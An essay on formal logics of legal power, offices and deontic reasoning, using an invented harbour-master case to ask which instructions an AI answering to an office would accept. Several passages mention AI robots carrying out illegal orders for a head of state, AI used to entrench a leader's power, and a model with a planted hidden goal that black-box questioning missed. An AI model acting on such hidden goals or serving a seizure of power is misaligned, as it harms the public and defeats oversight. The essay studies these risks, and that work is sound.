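# Formal logics of legal power, institutional facts and roles for an AI that answers to an office

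## What would it take for an AI to answer to an office and not to a person?

An office is a position defined by rules, which set its powers and duties and determine how someone takes it up and leaves it. Harbour master, finance minister and company treasurer are offices; the officeholder is whoever occupies the position at a given time. People easily distinguish the two. If a minister resigns in April, a licence she signed in March is still valid, but one she signs in May has no legal force.

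In the law of agency and in economics, a principal is the party on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions the agent follows. If an AI system books travel for a user, the user is its principal. The principal is harder to identify when an AI system runs part of a port, a ministry or an army, because the person who types the instructions does so for an institution and will leave in a few years. One answer is to make the office the principal, an arrangement called a role principal. A person's instructions then bind the AI only when that person gives them as holder of the office and within the office's powers. Lawyers, logicians and computer scientists have spent about a century building formal languages for offices, powers and official acts, mostly with human officials or fairly simple software in mind. Those languages are a starting point for stating exactly which instructions such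 an AI should accept.

### The worry about personal loyalty

The motive for making an AI answer to an office is largely political. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse orders, and their reluctance has been an important check on rulers. An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove that check. Forethought does not expect slavish loyalty by default, and thinks there will probably be pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in the military and government. In one of its scenarios, though, a military under pressure from a rival hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. In some circumstances the robots then carry out illegal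 orders. Telling the AI to ignore leaders would not solve the problem because leaders do have legitimate authority, as Forethought concedes.

That scenario is invented and assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published it. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) imagines a milder version, in which officials train a model on one president's speeches, orders and social media posts and install it throughout the executive branch to check memos and recommendations. The model would also supply presidential opinions on matters the president had never considered, such as wetlands permits, and staff would keep it accurate by occasionally checking a few of its decisions with the president. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks today's tools suffice for this. The model would apply one officeholder's preferences across the whole executive branch, and a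 successor would have to retrain it.

An election fills an office without adding to its powers, so winning one does not entitle a president to an AI that acts on the president's preferences beyond those powers. Rozenshtein notes that, on the US Supreme Court's reasoning, a machine that repeats the elected president's preferences across millions of decisions looks like perfect democratic accountability. He finds that conclusion absurd.

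Several writers have proposed that AI in government be loyal to the law, much as US federal employees swear to be loyal to the Constitution. Federal News Network's *I do solemnly swear* (2021) explains that the employees' oath is not to a supervisor, an agency or even the president. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* asks for the same loyalty from AI models. The Foundation also wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, because the bodies now placed to evaluate frontier models are all inside that branch, which has little reason to look for a bias in its own favour. As a technical reason, it cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors who had the model's weights and training data found the goal, but a team that could only question the model did not, so a correct rule about whom to obey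 does not prove that a given model obeys it.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest proposal. It distinguishes a loyal "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal, from a law-following AI, which is also loyal but refuses illegal actions even when instructed to take them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would require law-following AI wherever AI exercises the government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, and suggests that Congress make this a condition of funding for the agents.

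Loyalty to the law does not by itself make an AI loyal to an office. O'Keefe and colleagues assume, for simplicity, a single human principal, and they use "breaking the law" to mean violating a legal duty. Suppose the principal is a harbour master. Her employers dismiss her in the morning, and in the afternoon she tells the port's AI to reopen a closed port. She no longer has the power to give this order, but giving it need not breach any duty in constitutional or criminal law, the two bodies of law that the article puts first. If the AI still takes her for its principal, it has no obvious reason to refuse.

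The article comes close to this point twice. It cites the rule of agency law that an agent need not follow instructions that exceed the principal's legal right to give them. A footnote also quotes Alexander Hamilton's view in *Federalist* No. 78 that an act of delegated authority is void if it is contrary to the commission behind it. A void act fails to have its intended legal effect, which is a different defect from being forbidden. A law-following AI that had the full port regulations and was instructed to check whether each order is void would handle the case of the dismissed harbour master correctly, but its designers would by then have built most of a role principal.

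### The harbour case

In an invented example, a harbour master may close a port for up to 72 hours and may lift a closure early. Before closing the port, the harbour master must consult the pilots, who guide ships in and out. A port board appoints the harbour master and can dismiss her. An AI runs the port's traffic system, assigning ships their slots and turning them away during a closure.

On Monday at noon Alba, the harbour master, closes the port for 72 hours without consulting the pilots. The AI should conclude that the port is closed until Thursday noon and that Alba has broken a duty. It should therefore turn ships away and record the missing consultation where the board will see it. An AI that disregarded every decision involving a breach of duty would keep sending ships into a legally closed port. This conclusion depends on the port's rule, which makes consultation a duty of the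 harbour master and not a condition of a valid closure. If the rule instead said that a closure without consultation has no effect, the AI should keep admitting ships.

The next day the board replaces Alba with Brun. From that moment the AI takes the harbour master's orders from Brun. Alba's closure of the port stays in force because she ordered it as harbour master. If Brun wants the port open before Thursday, he can lift the closure.

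That evening Alba orders the port reopened. The order has no effect, though the same words from the same account would have opened the port on Monday. Alba hasn't necessarily done anything wrong by sending it. The AI leaves the port closed and lets Brun know.

A week later, with no closure in force, Brun consults the pilots and orders a closure of 96 hours. He is the right person and he has followed the procedure, but the office cannot close a port for that long. The sensible conclusion is that the port is closed for 72 hours and that the last 24 have no effect. The AI should tell Brun so at once, since he may have needed four full days or none. (A stricter port could provide that an excessive order fails as a whole. On neither rule does Brun's order keep the port closed in the seventy-third hour.)

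Then Brun declares that the harbour master can no longer be dismissed. The declaration has no effect, because the powers to appoint and dismiss belong to the board and Brun has no power to take them away. The jurist Wesley Hohfeld called this lack of power a "disability". If the board replaces Brun the following morning, the AI should take its orders from the replacement. An AI that accepted the declaration would serve Brun for as long as he liked, and he would still give every order as harbour master. That is a small-scale example of what Forethought worries about.

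### Six tests for a formalism

A competent port clerk would reach all of these conclusions in a few minutes. A formal language meant to guide or check the AI must derive them from stated rules and facts. The case provides six tests for such a language.

1. Succession of holders. When Brun takes over from Alba, the only thing that should need updating is the record of who holds the office. "Obey Alba" fails immediately. "Obey the harbour master" does better, but it can still fail if the closure lapses on Tuesday because the person who ordered it is no longer harbour master.

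2. Private versus official acts. The language must separate what Alba does as harbour master from what she does as Alba. Her dismissal makes this easy on Tuesday evening. A sitting holder is harder: if Brun asks the AI to let his brother's yacht in ahead of the queue, he may be managing traffic or asking a favour, and nothing in his name or his password settles which.

3. Validity versus permission. The AI needs two separate verdicts on each act, since every combination can occur. An ordinary closure after consultation is valid and permitted. Alba's closure is valid and not permitted. Her message after the dismissal has no effect, yet she may be free to send it. A forged board resolution has no effect and is forbidden as well.

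4. Limits on power. Brun runs into two different limits, one on quantity (72 hours) and one on subject matter (he cannot touch dismissal at all). An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner's *AI can help fix America's quasi-deep state* would use AI to make the federal bureaucracy loyal to the president "and his successors". That formula takes care of succession and leaves out limits entirely. Limits also interact with succession. Had Brun ordered a fresh closure on Wednesday, someone would have had to decide whether the 72 hours start again with a new order or count from Alba's. The rule as written leaves that open, and a good formalism should expose the gap instead of filling it silently.

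5. Change and exceptions in the rules. Suppose the port's rules drop the duty to consult when a tanker is leaking oil, or whoever has the authority to amend them raises the limit to 96 hours. Brun's four-day closure would then be good if he ordered it after the amendment, and still excessive if he ordered it before. The language has to handle both without letting Brun amend the rules by announcement. Real offices blur this line, because some of them include a power to interpret. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the US president can issue readings of the law that bind the executive branch, and they leave open whether a statute requiring law-following AI would intrude on that authority. A harbour master with a similar power might discover that "72 hours" means working hours.

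6. Facts that can be checked. Every conclusion above rests on facts: who holds the office now, whether the pilots were consulted, when the closure began. Forethought asks what an AI should do when it lacks the context to judge whether an action is illegal, and the port's AI would be in that position if all it had was an email announcing that Brun had replaced Alba. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prison warden who fabricates a note from the prison physician so that the pharmacist withholds a prisoner's medicine. The pharmacist's rule, to follow the physician's instructions, was sound, and the prisoner's eyesight suffered permanent damage because the note was false. A usable formalism should therefore tie each condition to something the AI can look up, such as the board's register of appointments or the pilots' log, and should say what follows when the record is missing.

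## What are legal powers and immunities?

When the board dismissed Alba, she lost the ability to change the duties of ships' captains by ordering the port closed. Lawyers call such an ability a legal power. Hohfeld analysed these powers in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) and extended the analysis in a second article in 1917. Most later work on legal powers, in law and in computer science, starts from these articles.

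### Hohfeld's eight positions

Hohfeld complained that judges used the word "right" for several different things and drew bad conclusions as a result. In one of his examples, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise to let him. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and they don't wrong him if they hold on to the dish so tightly that he gets none. He is free to eat, but he has no claim that the others stand aside. Hohfeld criticized an eminent English judge for inferring from a man's liberty to trade that everyone else had a duty not to hinder him, because that duty doesn't follow automatically from the liberty.

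Hohfeld thought formal definitions of the basic legal positions were unsatisfactory or even useless, so he set out how the positions relate to each other instead. There are eight, and each is held by one person in relation to another.

| Position | Correlative (the other person's position) | Opposite (what someone without it has) | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim, or right in the strict sense | Duty | No-right | A landowner can require her neighbour to stay off her land. |
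| Duty | Claim | Privilege | The neighbour must stay off. |
| Privilege | No-right | Duty | The landowner may walk there herself. |
| No-right | Privilege | Claim | The neighbour cannot require her to keep off it. |
| Power | Liability | Disability | The owner of a bicycle can make it a friend's by giving it away. |
| Liability | Power | Immunity | A citizen may have to sit on a jury if the court summons her. |
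| Immunity | Disability | Liability | A house stays its owner's even if a neighbour signs a contract selling it. |
| Disability | Immunity | Power | A wedding guest cannot marry the couple by reading out the registrar's words. |

A correlative is the same relation described from the other party's side. An opposite is a negation, but a privilege negates a duty to do the contrary. A privilege to enter a field therefore rules out a duty to stay away from it, but is compatible with a duty to enter it. For example, someone who has promised to visit her own field has both a privilege and a duty to go there.

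The upper half of the table covers what people may or must do, and the lower half covers who can change people's positions, including their powers. For instance, when the port board appoints a harbour master, it uses one power to create another.

In Hohfeld's sense, a person is under a liability when somebody else can change their legal position, for better or worse. If the owner of a watch abandons it, everyone else gains the privilege of taking it and the power to become its owner by doing so. They were all under a liability to that change, even though it benefits them. Hohfeld also applied the term to innkeepers. On his analysis, an innkeeper has a duty to serve a traveller only once the traveller imposes it by asking for a room and offering to pay. Until then, the innkeeper is under a liability to have that duty imposed. Hohfeld was correcting a common view, found in a textbook whose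 writer struggled to explain it, that an innkeeper already has a duty to serve every member of the public.

The captain of a ship approaching the port on Monday morning is in much the same position as the innkeeper. He has no duty to stay out, but he is under a liability to the harbour master, and Alba's order at noon imposes that duty on him.

An immunity protects its holder from changes of this sort. The board has an immunity against Brun because nothing he declares can change its power to dismiss him. Brun has the matching disability, and he is also under a liability to dismissal. As harbour master, he has power over captains and is subject to the board's power, so a list of "the harbour master's rights" would be a poor guide for an AI. The AI needs to know what changes each party can make, and to whose position.

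### Power as control over a legal change

Legal relations can change without anyone choosing it, as when a flood destroys goods or a tenant dies. They can also change because of facts that people control. In those cases, according to Hohfeld, the person whose "volitional control is paramount" has the legal power to make the change. He considered this approximation good enough for practical purposes and thought that a closer analysis might become metaphysical.

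His account depends on distinguishing legal relations from the physical and mental facts that produce them, which he called "operative facts". Suppose someone receives a letter offering to sell her a piece of land. The offer is an event, and it is over once the letter arrives. From then on, she has the power to make a contract by accepting, and the seller has the corresponding liability. Lawyers are describing this continuing relation when they say that the offer "remains open". Alba's closure works the same way. Her order was finished a moment after noon on Monday, but the duties it created last until Thursday. Her dismissal in between removes her power to create new duties but doesn't affect the existing ones.

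Hohfeld also separated operative facts from evidence. When someone produces a signed contract in court months later, it helps to prove that an agreement took place but no longer creates anything. Similarly, the entry in the port's log is evidence of Alba's order. An AI that confused the order with the entry would reopen the port if somebody accidentally deleted the entry.

He also distinguished having a power from being free to use it. If a landowner promises one person not to sell her land to another, she still has the power to make that sale, but she breaks her promise if she does.

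Hohfeld compares the powers of public officers to those of agents. A principal who appoints an agent to sell his house gives the agent a power and puts himself under the matching liability. Hohfeld thought that the old maxim "he who acts through another acts himself" only obscured this. His example of a public officer is a sheriff who sells a debtor's property under a writ of execution, a court order to seize and sell property to pay a debt. Without the writ, the sheriff has no more power to sell the debtor's land than a stranger has. Even when there is a writ, the debtor may have a liability to the sale of some parcels of land and an immunity from the sale of others.

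The comparison is useful because it treats an officer's power as something specific, with a source and limits. It also means that the harbour master, though she instructs the port's AI, is in some ways like an agent herself, since she acts with powers that somebody else gave her. The likeness is only partial, because a principal chooses his agent and can normally dismiss him, whereas the debtor did not choose the sheriff and cannot dismiss him. The people subject to an office's power are usually in the debtor's position, so they have more reason than an ordinary principal to want its limits checked.

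Hohfeld's relations hold between persons, and the port's AI traffic system is not a legal person, so it fits awkwardly into his scheme. When Alba closes the port, the new legal duties fall on captains and shipping companies. For the closure to bind the AI too, its designers have to add a rule that gives it something like a liability to the harbour master's valid orders.

### Hart on nullity and succession

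In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued against an older theory, associated with John Austin, that law consists of orders backed by threats and issued by a sovereign whom most people habitually obey. Two of Hart's arguments matter for offices.

One difference between rules that confer powers and rules that impose duties is what happens when someone fails to follow them. A person who signs a will before one witness, where the law requires two, has committed no offence and faces no punishment. The will has no effect, which lawyers call nullity. Hart gave two reasons not to treat nullity as a sort of sanction, as defenders of the older theory might. First, nullity need not hurt anyone, since a judge may not care that one of his orders is void. Second, "do not steal" still makes sense as a rule without a punishment for stealing, but a rule requiring two witnesses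 would require nothing if badly witnessed wills were valid. Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, reports a similar contrast from the logician David Makinson: acting without permission exposes a person to a sanction, while someone who acts without power has not done the act at all.

So when Alba orders the port reopened on Tuesday evening, the AI has no valid order to disobey, and leaving the port closed is no more defiant than a bank's refusal to cash an unsigned cheque. I think this is Hart's most useful point for designing such systems, because people reasonably worry about AI that overrides its principal.

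The jurist Hans Kelsen had suggested doing without separate power-conferring rules by folding them into the conditions of rules about what officials must do. The port's rulebook might then contain a long instruction to turn ships away if someone the board has appointed ordered a closure less than 72 hours ago and nobody in the same post has since lifted it. Programmers may find this attractive because the traffic system only has to decide whether to admit a ship. Hart objected that it distorts how people use these rules. A harbour master reads the port's rules to find out how she can close the port, and she would have to reconstruct the answer from a rule addressed to the traffic system.

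Hart's other argument concerns succession. In his example, the people of a country have long obeyed an absolute monarch, Rex I. He dies, and his son, Rex II, issues his first order. Nobody is yet in the habit of obeying Rex II, so on the older theory his order is not yet law, and the country has no lawmaker until a new habit forms. Actual monarchies avoid this gap because people accept a rule about the office, for instance that the eldest son succeeds. Such a rule can cover kings who are not yet born, which a habit of obeying one man cannot do. A habit of obedience also doesn't give anyone the right to make law, since people could obey a gunman for years without his gaining that right.

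Old laws raise the same difficulty. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman under the Witchcraft Act of 1735, although nobody then alive had ever been in the habit of obeying the Parliament that passed it.

A system that has learned from years of Alba's instructions resembles the subjects of Rex I. It may have learned to obey Alba, the account she uses, or whoever is harbour master. We can't tell which from her instructions, because until Tuesday every one came from all three.

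### Showing an intention

Hohfeld's test of volitional control is too broad. He himself notes that a man who assaults another gives his victim the privilege of self-defence. The assault is voluntary and changes their legal relations, so on a literal reading the attacker has a legal power to confer that privilege, though hardly any lawyer would say so.

Lindahl and Reidhav (2017) define legal power more narrowly in *Legal Power*. A person exercises a legal power only if the legal effect depends on their showing an intention to achieve it. The victim of an assault may defend himself whatever the attacker meant or showed, so the assault has what they call a "direct effect" and is not an exercise of power. Likewise, a harbour master does not exercise a power when she crashes her launch into a pier and has to pay for the damage.

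Their definition also separates power from the practical ability to produce a legal result. Suppose a pilot notices that Alba closes the port whenever he reports thick fog. He can get the port closed almost at will, but he has no power to close it. Brun, stuck on a boat without a phone signal, has the power but cannot use it for now. Power is also separate from permission, as Alba's closure without consultation shows.

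Lindahl and Reidhav think several well-known accounts of legal power are too broad. Hart compared powers to "recipes for creating duties", but many things that nobody would call powers are also recipes for legal effects. Others have used the philosopher John Searle's constitutive rules, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C" and make possible acts that could not exist without the institution. Making a contract is such an act, but so is theft, which presupposes the institution of ownership, and nobody has a legal power to steal.

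The intention must be shown, which matters for an AI that is good at guessing what people want. A travel assistant can often serve people well by acting on a guess. But if Brun remarks on a call that the fog looks bad enough to close the port, he has not closed it, even if the AI can confidently predict that he is about to. The model in Rozenshtein's scenario fails the test more plainly, because it supplies a president's opinions on matters the president never considered. If a decision takes legal effect only when the president exercises a power, predicting the decision does not exercise that power. The president could exercise it by adopting the output afterwards, although an official who approves thousands of such outputs in a batch may show very little intention about any one of them.

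Lindahl and Reidhav limit their definition to one physical person acting by his or her own behaviour. They leave power that a group holds jointly, and power exercised through representatives, to a second paper. They maintain that every variety ultimately relies on this basic kind. The definition therefore fits Alba and Brun quite well. It does not directly fit the port board, since no member can appoint a harbour master alone, and Alba and Brun both hold their positions through the board's decision.

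### Who holds the power of an office?

Alba and Brun each take up and leave the post of harbour master, but the power to close the port always seems to remain, so it is hard to say whose power it is.

Hohfeld would have to answer by naming a human being. In earlier articles on the liability of stockholders, he had treated a corporation as natural persons doing business under special legal forms, and all of its conduct as theirs. His second article, *Fundamental legal conceptions as applied in judicial reasoning* (1917), took a similar approach to property. It treated a right "in rem", such as ownership of land, as many separate claims, each corresponding to a duty of one other person, rather than as a right against a thing.

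Markovich reads powers in the same way. She argues that an American state's power to summon jurors consists of relations with particular citizens, even though it looks general, and that no American state has this power over her because she is Hungarian. The power to close the port would then be a collection of relations, one for each captain who might want to come in. Each relation would connect a captain to Alba until Tuesday and to Brun afterwards.

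Hohfeld regarded talk of "transferring" a legal interest as figurative. In his view, the old owner's interest ends and somebody else acquires a new, corresponding one. On this account the office's power does not outlast its holder, so Alba's power ended when the board replaced her, and Brun acquired a new one with the same content.

The two powers correspond because the rule behind them gives the power to whoever meets a description. "The harbour master may close the port for up to 72 hours" names nobody, just like a rule about drivers over seventy, so the office itself doesn't have to hold the power as a separate entity. Hohfeld could accept this, since he says that a witness's privilege not to incriminate himself arises from general rules and would belong to any person in similar circumstances. The reply also fits Hart's rule of succession and gives the AI a workable procedure. The AI finds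 out who was harbour master when the order came, then checks whether the order was within the power.

It must be clear, though, that the rule uses a description. American courts disagreed about this in tax cases that Hohfeld cites. The US Supreme Court held that one railroad's tax exemption did not pass to the buyer of the line at a foreclosure sale, because the exemption was meant for the original company alone. A Texas court took the view that another railroad's exemption belonged to the property and passed to whoever became the owner. The same problem could arise if a port board resolved that "Alba may waive mooring fees", because the table of positions does not settle whether Brun may waive them too.

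The description also does not explain what continues from one holder to the next. Suppose that Alba, as harbour master, promises a shipping line a berth in June. If Brun is harbour master by then, he has to provide the berth, though Alba made the promise, and she no longer owes anything. If the duty simply falls on whoever is harbour master in June, the shipping line has a claim against no one while the post is vacant, and the promise seems to lapse and revive with the board's timetable. The unanswered question about the 72 hours is similar, since it is not obvious why the time Alba used should count against Brun if his power is a new one.

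Lawyers often deal with such cases by making the office itself a legal person. In English law, each bishop is a "corporation sole", a corporation with one member at a time, which keeps its property and obligations when the holder changes. Hohfeld would presumably call this shorthand for a set of rules about successive human beings, but people may not easily do without it. *Hohfeld and the Theory of in Rem Rights* (Newman 2017) makes a related criticism of the 1917 article, which it says fails to account for how useful the distinction between rights in rem and rights against particular persons is, both for thinking and for guiding conduct. A stranger can keep off a field without knowing who owns it. Similarly, a captain who hears that the harbour master has closed the port knows what to do, whether or not he has heard of Alba. For an AI, I would give the office its own entry in the records,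 attach the promises and the hours used to that entry, and leave open whether it stands for anything beyond the people and the rules.

The board makes Brun meet the description by exercising its own power to appoint, and its members hold that power because they also meet a description. COHUBICOL's *Legal powers*, a working definition from a research project on law and computing, allows for such chains, since a legal power can be a power to attribute further powers, and in a state the chains lead back to the constitution. Hart thought they end in a rule that officials accept in practice and that no earlier power created. If so, an AI that answers to the harbour master ultimately relies on how people in the wider legal system behave, which the port's register of appointments doesn't record.

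Brun also meets the description all day long, even when he is asking a favour for his brother's yacht. The rule identifies him as the person with the power but does not identify which of his acts exercise it. The logics of acting in a role are largely attempts to specify those acts.

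## Is a legal power just a kind of permission?

"The harbour master may close the port for up to 72 hours" can mean that she breaks no duty by closing the port, or that her order gives captains a duty to stay out. Rulebooks use "may" for both, and usually both are true. Logicians had a well-developed logic of permission before they had one of legal power, so defining a power as a special kind of permission was a natural step. Lars Lindahl, a Swedish legal theorist, proposed such a definition in 1977. If his definition worked, an AI that answers to an office would need to reason only about what people are required and permitted to do.

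### Obligation, permission and ideal worlds

In 1951 the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright launched modern deontic logic by treating obligation and permission much like necessity and possibility. According to *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024), Alan Anderson and Arthur Prior helped develop this idea into standard deontic logic.

The system has three operators. For any statement X, OX means that X is obligatory, PX that X is permitted, and FX that X is forbidden. Only O is basic. PX is short for ¬O¬X, which means there is no obligation for X to be false, and FX is short for O¬X.

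*Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency* (Carmo, 2007) gives the usual interpretation, which uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could be. Each world has at least one ideal version. OX is true if X holds in every ideal version, PX if X holds in at least one, and FX if X holds in none. For example, in every ideal version of Monday in which Alba closes the port, she has consulted the pilots.

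Two axioms do most of the work:

- K: O(X → Y) → (OX → OY). Suppose a tanker must carry a pilot, and it must be the case that if the tanker carries a pilot, it flies a certain flag. Then the tanker must fly the flag.
- D: OX → PX. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

The logic also has a rule that anything provable in it is obligatory. Together with K, this yields a rule of consequence: if Y follows logically from X, then OY follows from OX. This is because if X holds in every ideal world, so does everything that X entails.

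Both the axioms and the worlds are too simple for real offices. Suppose the board orders Brun to keep the port open and a health ministry, with equal authority, orders him to close it. Axiom D rules out this situation, because no ideal world contains a port that is both open and closed. Duties that arise from a breach are also hard to represent. Suppose a harbour master who fails to consult the pilots must report the failure. If Alba fails to consult them on Monday, the ideal versions of Monday don't show what she should do next, because she always consults the pilots in them. Logicians developed several replacements for such duties, and a footnote in the survey chapter *Deontic Logic* calls the name "standard" a misnomer nowadays. People still use the system, though. *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) bases its account of the right to privacy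 on a version of it.

### Who has to act?

"It is obligatory that the wreck is gone" doesn't specify who must remove it. To identify that person, Stig Kanger, Ingmar Pörn and Lindahl added an operator for action, E(x, s), which means that agent x brings about the state of affairs s. A borrower's duty to return a library book is then written O E(borrower, the book is back), where O means "it is obligatory that".

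The central axiom for this operator is the success axiom, E(x, s) → s. If Alba brings it about that the gate is shut, then the gate is shut, so a failed attempt does not count. In *Normative Positions*, a survey of this tradition, Sergot assumes only one other principle, that logically equivalent results are interchangeable. The operator does not record how x produced the result or whether x meant to.

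It can still express distinctions that ordinary rules often leave unclear. A passer-by can be forbidden to shut a gate, O¬E(x, shut), without having a duty to keep it open, O E(x, not shut). The operator can also be nested, as in E(x, E(y, s)), where x gets y to bring about s. Carmo uses this to examine a hospital rule that patients have no right of access to their own records. The rule could mean only that patients may not read their records, or also that doctors must see to it that they don't. An AI that controlled access to the records would need to know which meaning was intended.

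Combining this operator with O causes trouble, however. Carmo calls the problem the transmission of obligations, and it takes two steps to derive:

1. By the success axiom, E(x, E(y, s)) → E(y, s). If x gets y to do something, y does it.
2. By the rule of consequence, O E(x, E(y, s)) → O E(y, s). If x must get y to do something, y must do it.

Suppose the harbour master must see to it that the owner of a wreck removes it. It follows in the logic that the owner already has a duty to remove it. In fact he may have no such duty until she serves him with a notice, and in some ports she might have to pay him to do it. Much of an official's job is getting other people to act, so this case is not unusual. An AI using the logic would report the owner for breaking a duty that nobody had imposed. The harbour master's power to impose the duty would also be pointless, because under the logic the owner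 would already have it.

Carmo derives another unwelcome result from the same rule. If x brings about s, nobody else brings about the opposite, so if x has a duty to bring about s, y is forbidden to prevent s. For example, if a tug master must bring a ship in and a health officer must keep it out, it follows that the health officer is forbidden to do her duty.

The usual repair is to define O so that the rule of consequence no longer fully applies to it. A duty to close the port and notify the pilots would then not automatically include a duty to close the port, and designers would have to add back each such inference they wanted.

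### Mapping the possible positions

Kanger and Lindahl used O, P and E to make Hohfeld's claims, duties and privileges precise. The formula P E(man, the salad is eaten) means that the man may eat the shrimp salad, but it leaves open whether the owners may stop him. Sergot adapts an example of Lindahl's in which a landowner may put up a fence on her boundary and her neighbour is not permitted to see to it that there is no fence. Expressing this takes two formulas, one about each person, and Hohfeld's judge wrongly inferred the second from the first.

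They then tried to list every position a person could have. In Lindahl's version, an agent can do three things about a state of affairs: bring it about, bring about its opposite, or stay passive. A position specifies which of these are permitted. At least one must be permitted, because every world has an ideal version, so there are 2³ − 1 = 7 positions. The examples in the table mostly concern a gate, with s standing for "the gate is shut".

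| Type | Bring about s | Bring about not-s | Stay passive | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | A gatekeeper with full discretion |
| 2 | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | A watchman who may shut the gate but not open it |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | A judge who may imprison or free a prisoner but must do one or the other |
| 4 | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | A pilot who may open the gate but not shut it |
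| 5 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | A gatekeeper with orders to shut it |
| 6 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | A passer-by who must leave it alone |
| 7 | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | A gatekeeper with orders to open it |

Kanger's earlier list has six types because it does not separate the judge from the gatekeeper with full discretion. Assigning one of the six types to each of two people gives 36 combinations. Ten are contradictory, since one person has a duty to bring something about while the other may bring about the opposite, and this leaves 26. The tug master and the health officer are such a pair, so the figure of 26 depends on the inference that Carmo finds objectionable.

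Lindahl's seven types give 49 pairs, of which 35 are consistent. His count rises to 127 when it includes rules about what two people do between them, such as a duty that one of two neighbours build a fence when neither is individually required to. Sergot reaches 255 by also asking whether s is true when nobody has brought it about. Under his general formula, the number of positions for three agents and two states of affairs has 78 digits.

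Sergot wrote a program that finds the right position by asking questions, so nobody has to read such a list. About two dozen questions were enough for a car park with two drivers and three cars. Some of them cover cases that the rule-writers may have missed, such as whether one driver may park both her cars at once. Software designers have used the theory too. DALMAS, a design for systems of software agents governed by norms, represents those norms with the one-agent types, according to *Normative Positions Within Norm Regulated Transition System Situations* (2014).

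Sergot acknowledges three gaps in the theory. It has no treatment of time, so it cannot distinguish a gatekeeper who may keep a banned car out from one who may remove it once it has parked. A port would need that distinction for ships. The theory also does not record to whom a duty is owed, and none of its 255 positions is a legal power in Hohfeld's sense. Kanger called P E(x, s) "power", but it means only that x is permitted to bring about s, and Sergot regrets the name.

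### Lindahl's definition

Lindahl's proposal was to put a duty inside the permission. Dong and Roy (2021), in *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences*, give his definition of j's power to impose a duty on i, which in the notation used here is:

P E(j, O E(i, s))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner part, O E(i, s), means that i must bring about s. The outer E means that j creates this duty, and the P means that j may do so. The harbour master's power over a captain is therefore her permission to impose on him a duty to keep his ship out.

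The same pattern covers other powers. Lifting a closure means seeing to it that the captain no longer has the duty. A person has an immunity when the relevant permission is missing. The formula can also describe an appointment: the board may see to it that Brun may see to it that captains must stay out.

Treating legal power as a kind of permission is attractive because it keeps the theory simple. Dong and Roy point out that powers then inherit all the logic already worked out for duties and permissions, whereas theories that treat power as a separate notion start with no connection between power and those notions. Suppose a national law provides that captains must never be under a duty to surrender their passports. No ideal world then contains such a duty, so none contains an official who creates one. No official therefore has the power to create one, which is how people broadly expect constitutional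 limits to work.

The definition also works when permission and power coincide. Markovich and colleagues describe two rights of Hungarian citizens to see politicians' declarations of assets. Members of parliament must publish theirs whether or not anyone asks, but a local representative has to submit hers for publication only if a citizen asks. In the second case the citizen has a power, because asking creates the duty. Citizens are also permitted to ask, so Lindahl's formula correctly attributes a power to them.

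### Valid though forbidden

The best-known counterexample comes from Makinson (1986), *On the formal representation of rights relations*. A priest's church forbids him to marry a certain couple, and he marries them anyway. He has broken a duty, but the marriage is valid. On Lindahl's definition, the priest had no power to marry them because he had no permission, so the marriage would be invalid.

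The case is realistic. *sacrament and ideology* (1983) explains that canon lawyers separate faults that invalidate a rite from faults that make it illegal but leave it valid. A wedding before a laicised priest (one who has left the clerical state), for example, is illegal but valid. Secular law makes the same distinction. Dong and Roy cite a German rule under which an agent who ignores his client's instructions can still bind the client to a sale, apparently to protect the other party. Neither the couple nor the seller should have to investigate a stranger's private instructions.

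A defender of the definition could reply that the church forbids only the ceremony, not the marriage. This doesn't help if the priest can marry people only by holding a ceremony. The ideal worlds contain no forbidden ceremony, so they contain no marriage by him either.

Alba's closure on Monday, which she ordered without consulting the pilots, has the same structure. An AI using Lindahl's definition would conclude that she had no power to close the port and would keep admitting ships.

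Even if we read the formula more generously, as a statement about closures in general, it doesn't distinguish forbidden closures that are valid from those that are void. On this reading Alba does have the power, because she may close the port if she consults first. But suppose a neighbouring port also forbids closures without consultation and treats them as void. Its harbour master may close the port in exactly the same circumstances as Alba, so the formula gives the same answer for both. Yet after a closure without consultation, the AI should turn ships away from Alba's port and admit them to the neighbouring one.

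### Permitted though void

The definition also fails in the opposite direction. Standard deontic logic treats an act as permitted whenever there is no obligation to refrain from it, which logicians call weak permission. Many acts without legal effect are permitted in this sense because no rule forbids them. For example, the law has little reason to prohibit a wedding guest from reading out the registrar's words, since doing so marries nobody.

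On Tuesday evening Alba, who is no longer harbour master, orders the port reopened. If no rule forbids a former harbour master to lift a closure, the formula gives her the power to lift it, and the AI obeys a void order. Brun's declaration that nobody can dismiss him is more worrying. The people who wrote the port's rules may never have thought to forbid such a declaration. An AI would accept it if it assumed that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, and that anyone permitted to do something has the legal power to do it.

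There are several possible patches. The rules could forbid every act outside a person's powers, but then a guest who read out the words as a joke would commit an offence. Or a power could require express permission. That would deal with Alba, Brun and the guest, but the priest would still count as having no power. Designers could also add a fixed truth that a former harbour master never changes anyone's duties. Alba would then lack the power under the logic, but only because someone had already worked out by other means that she lacked it.

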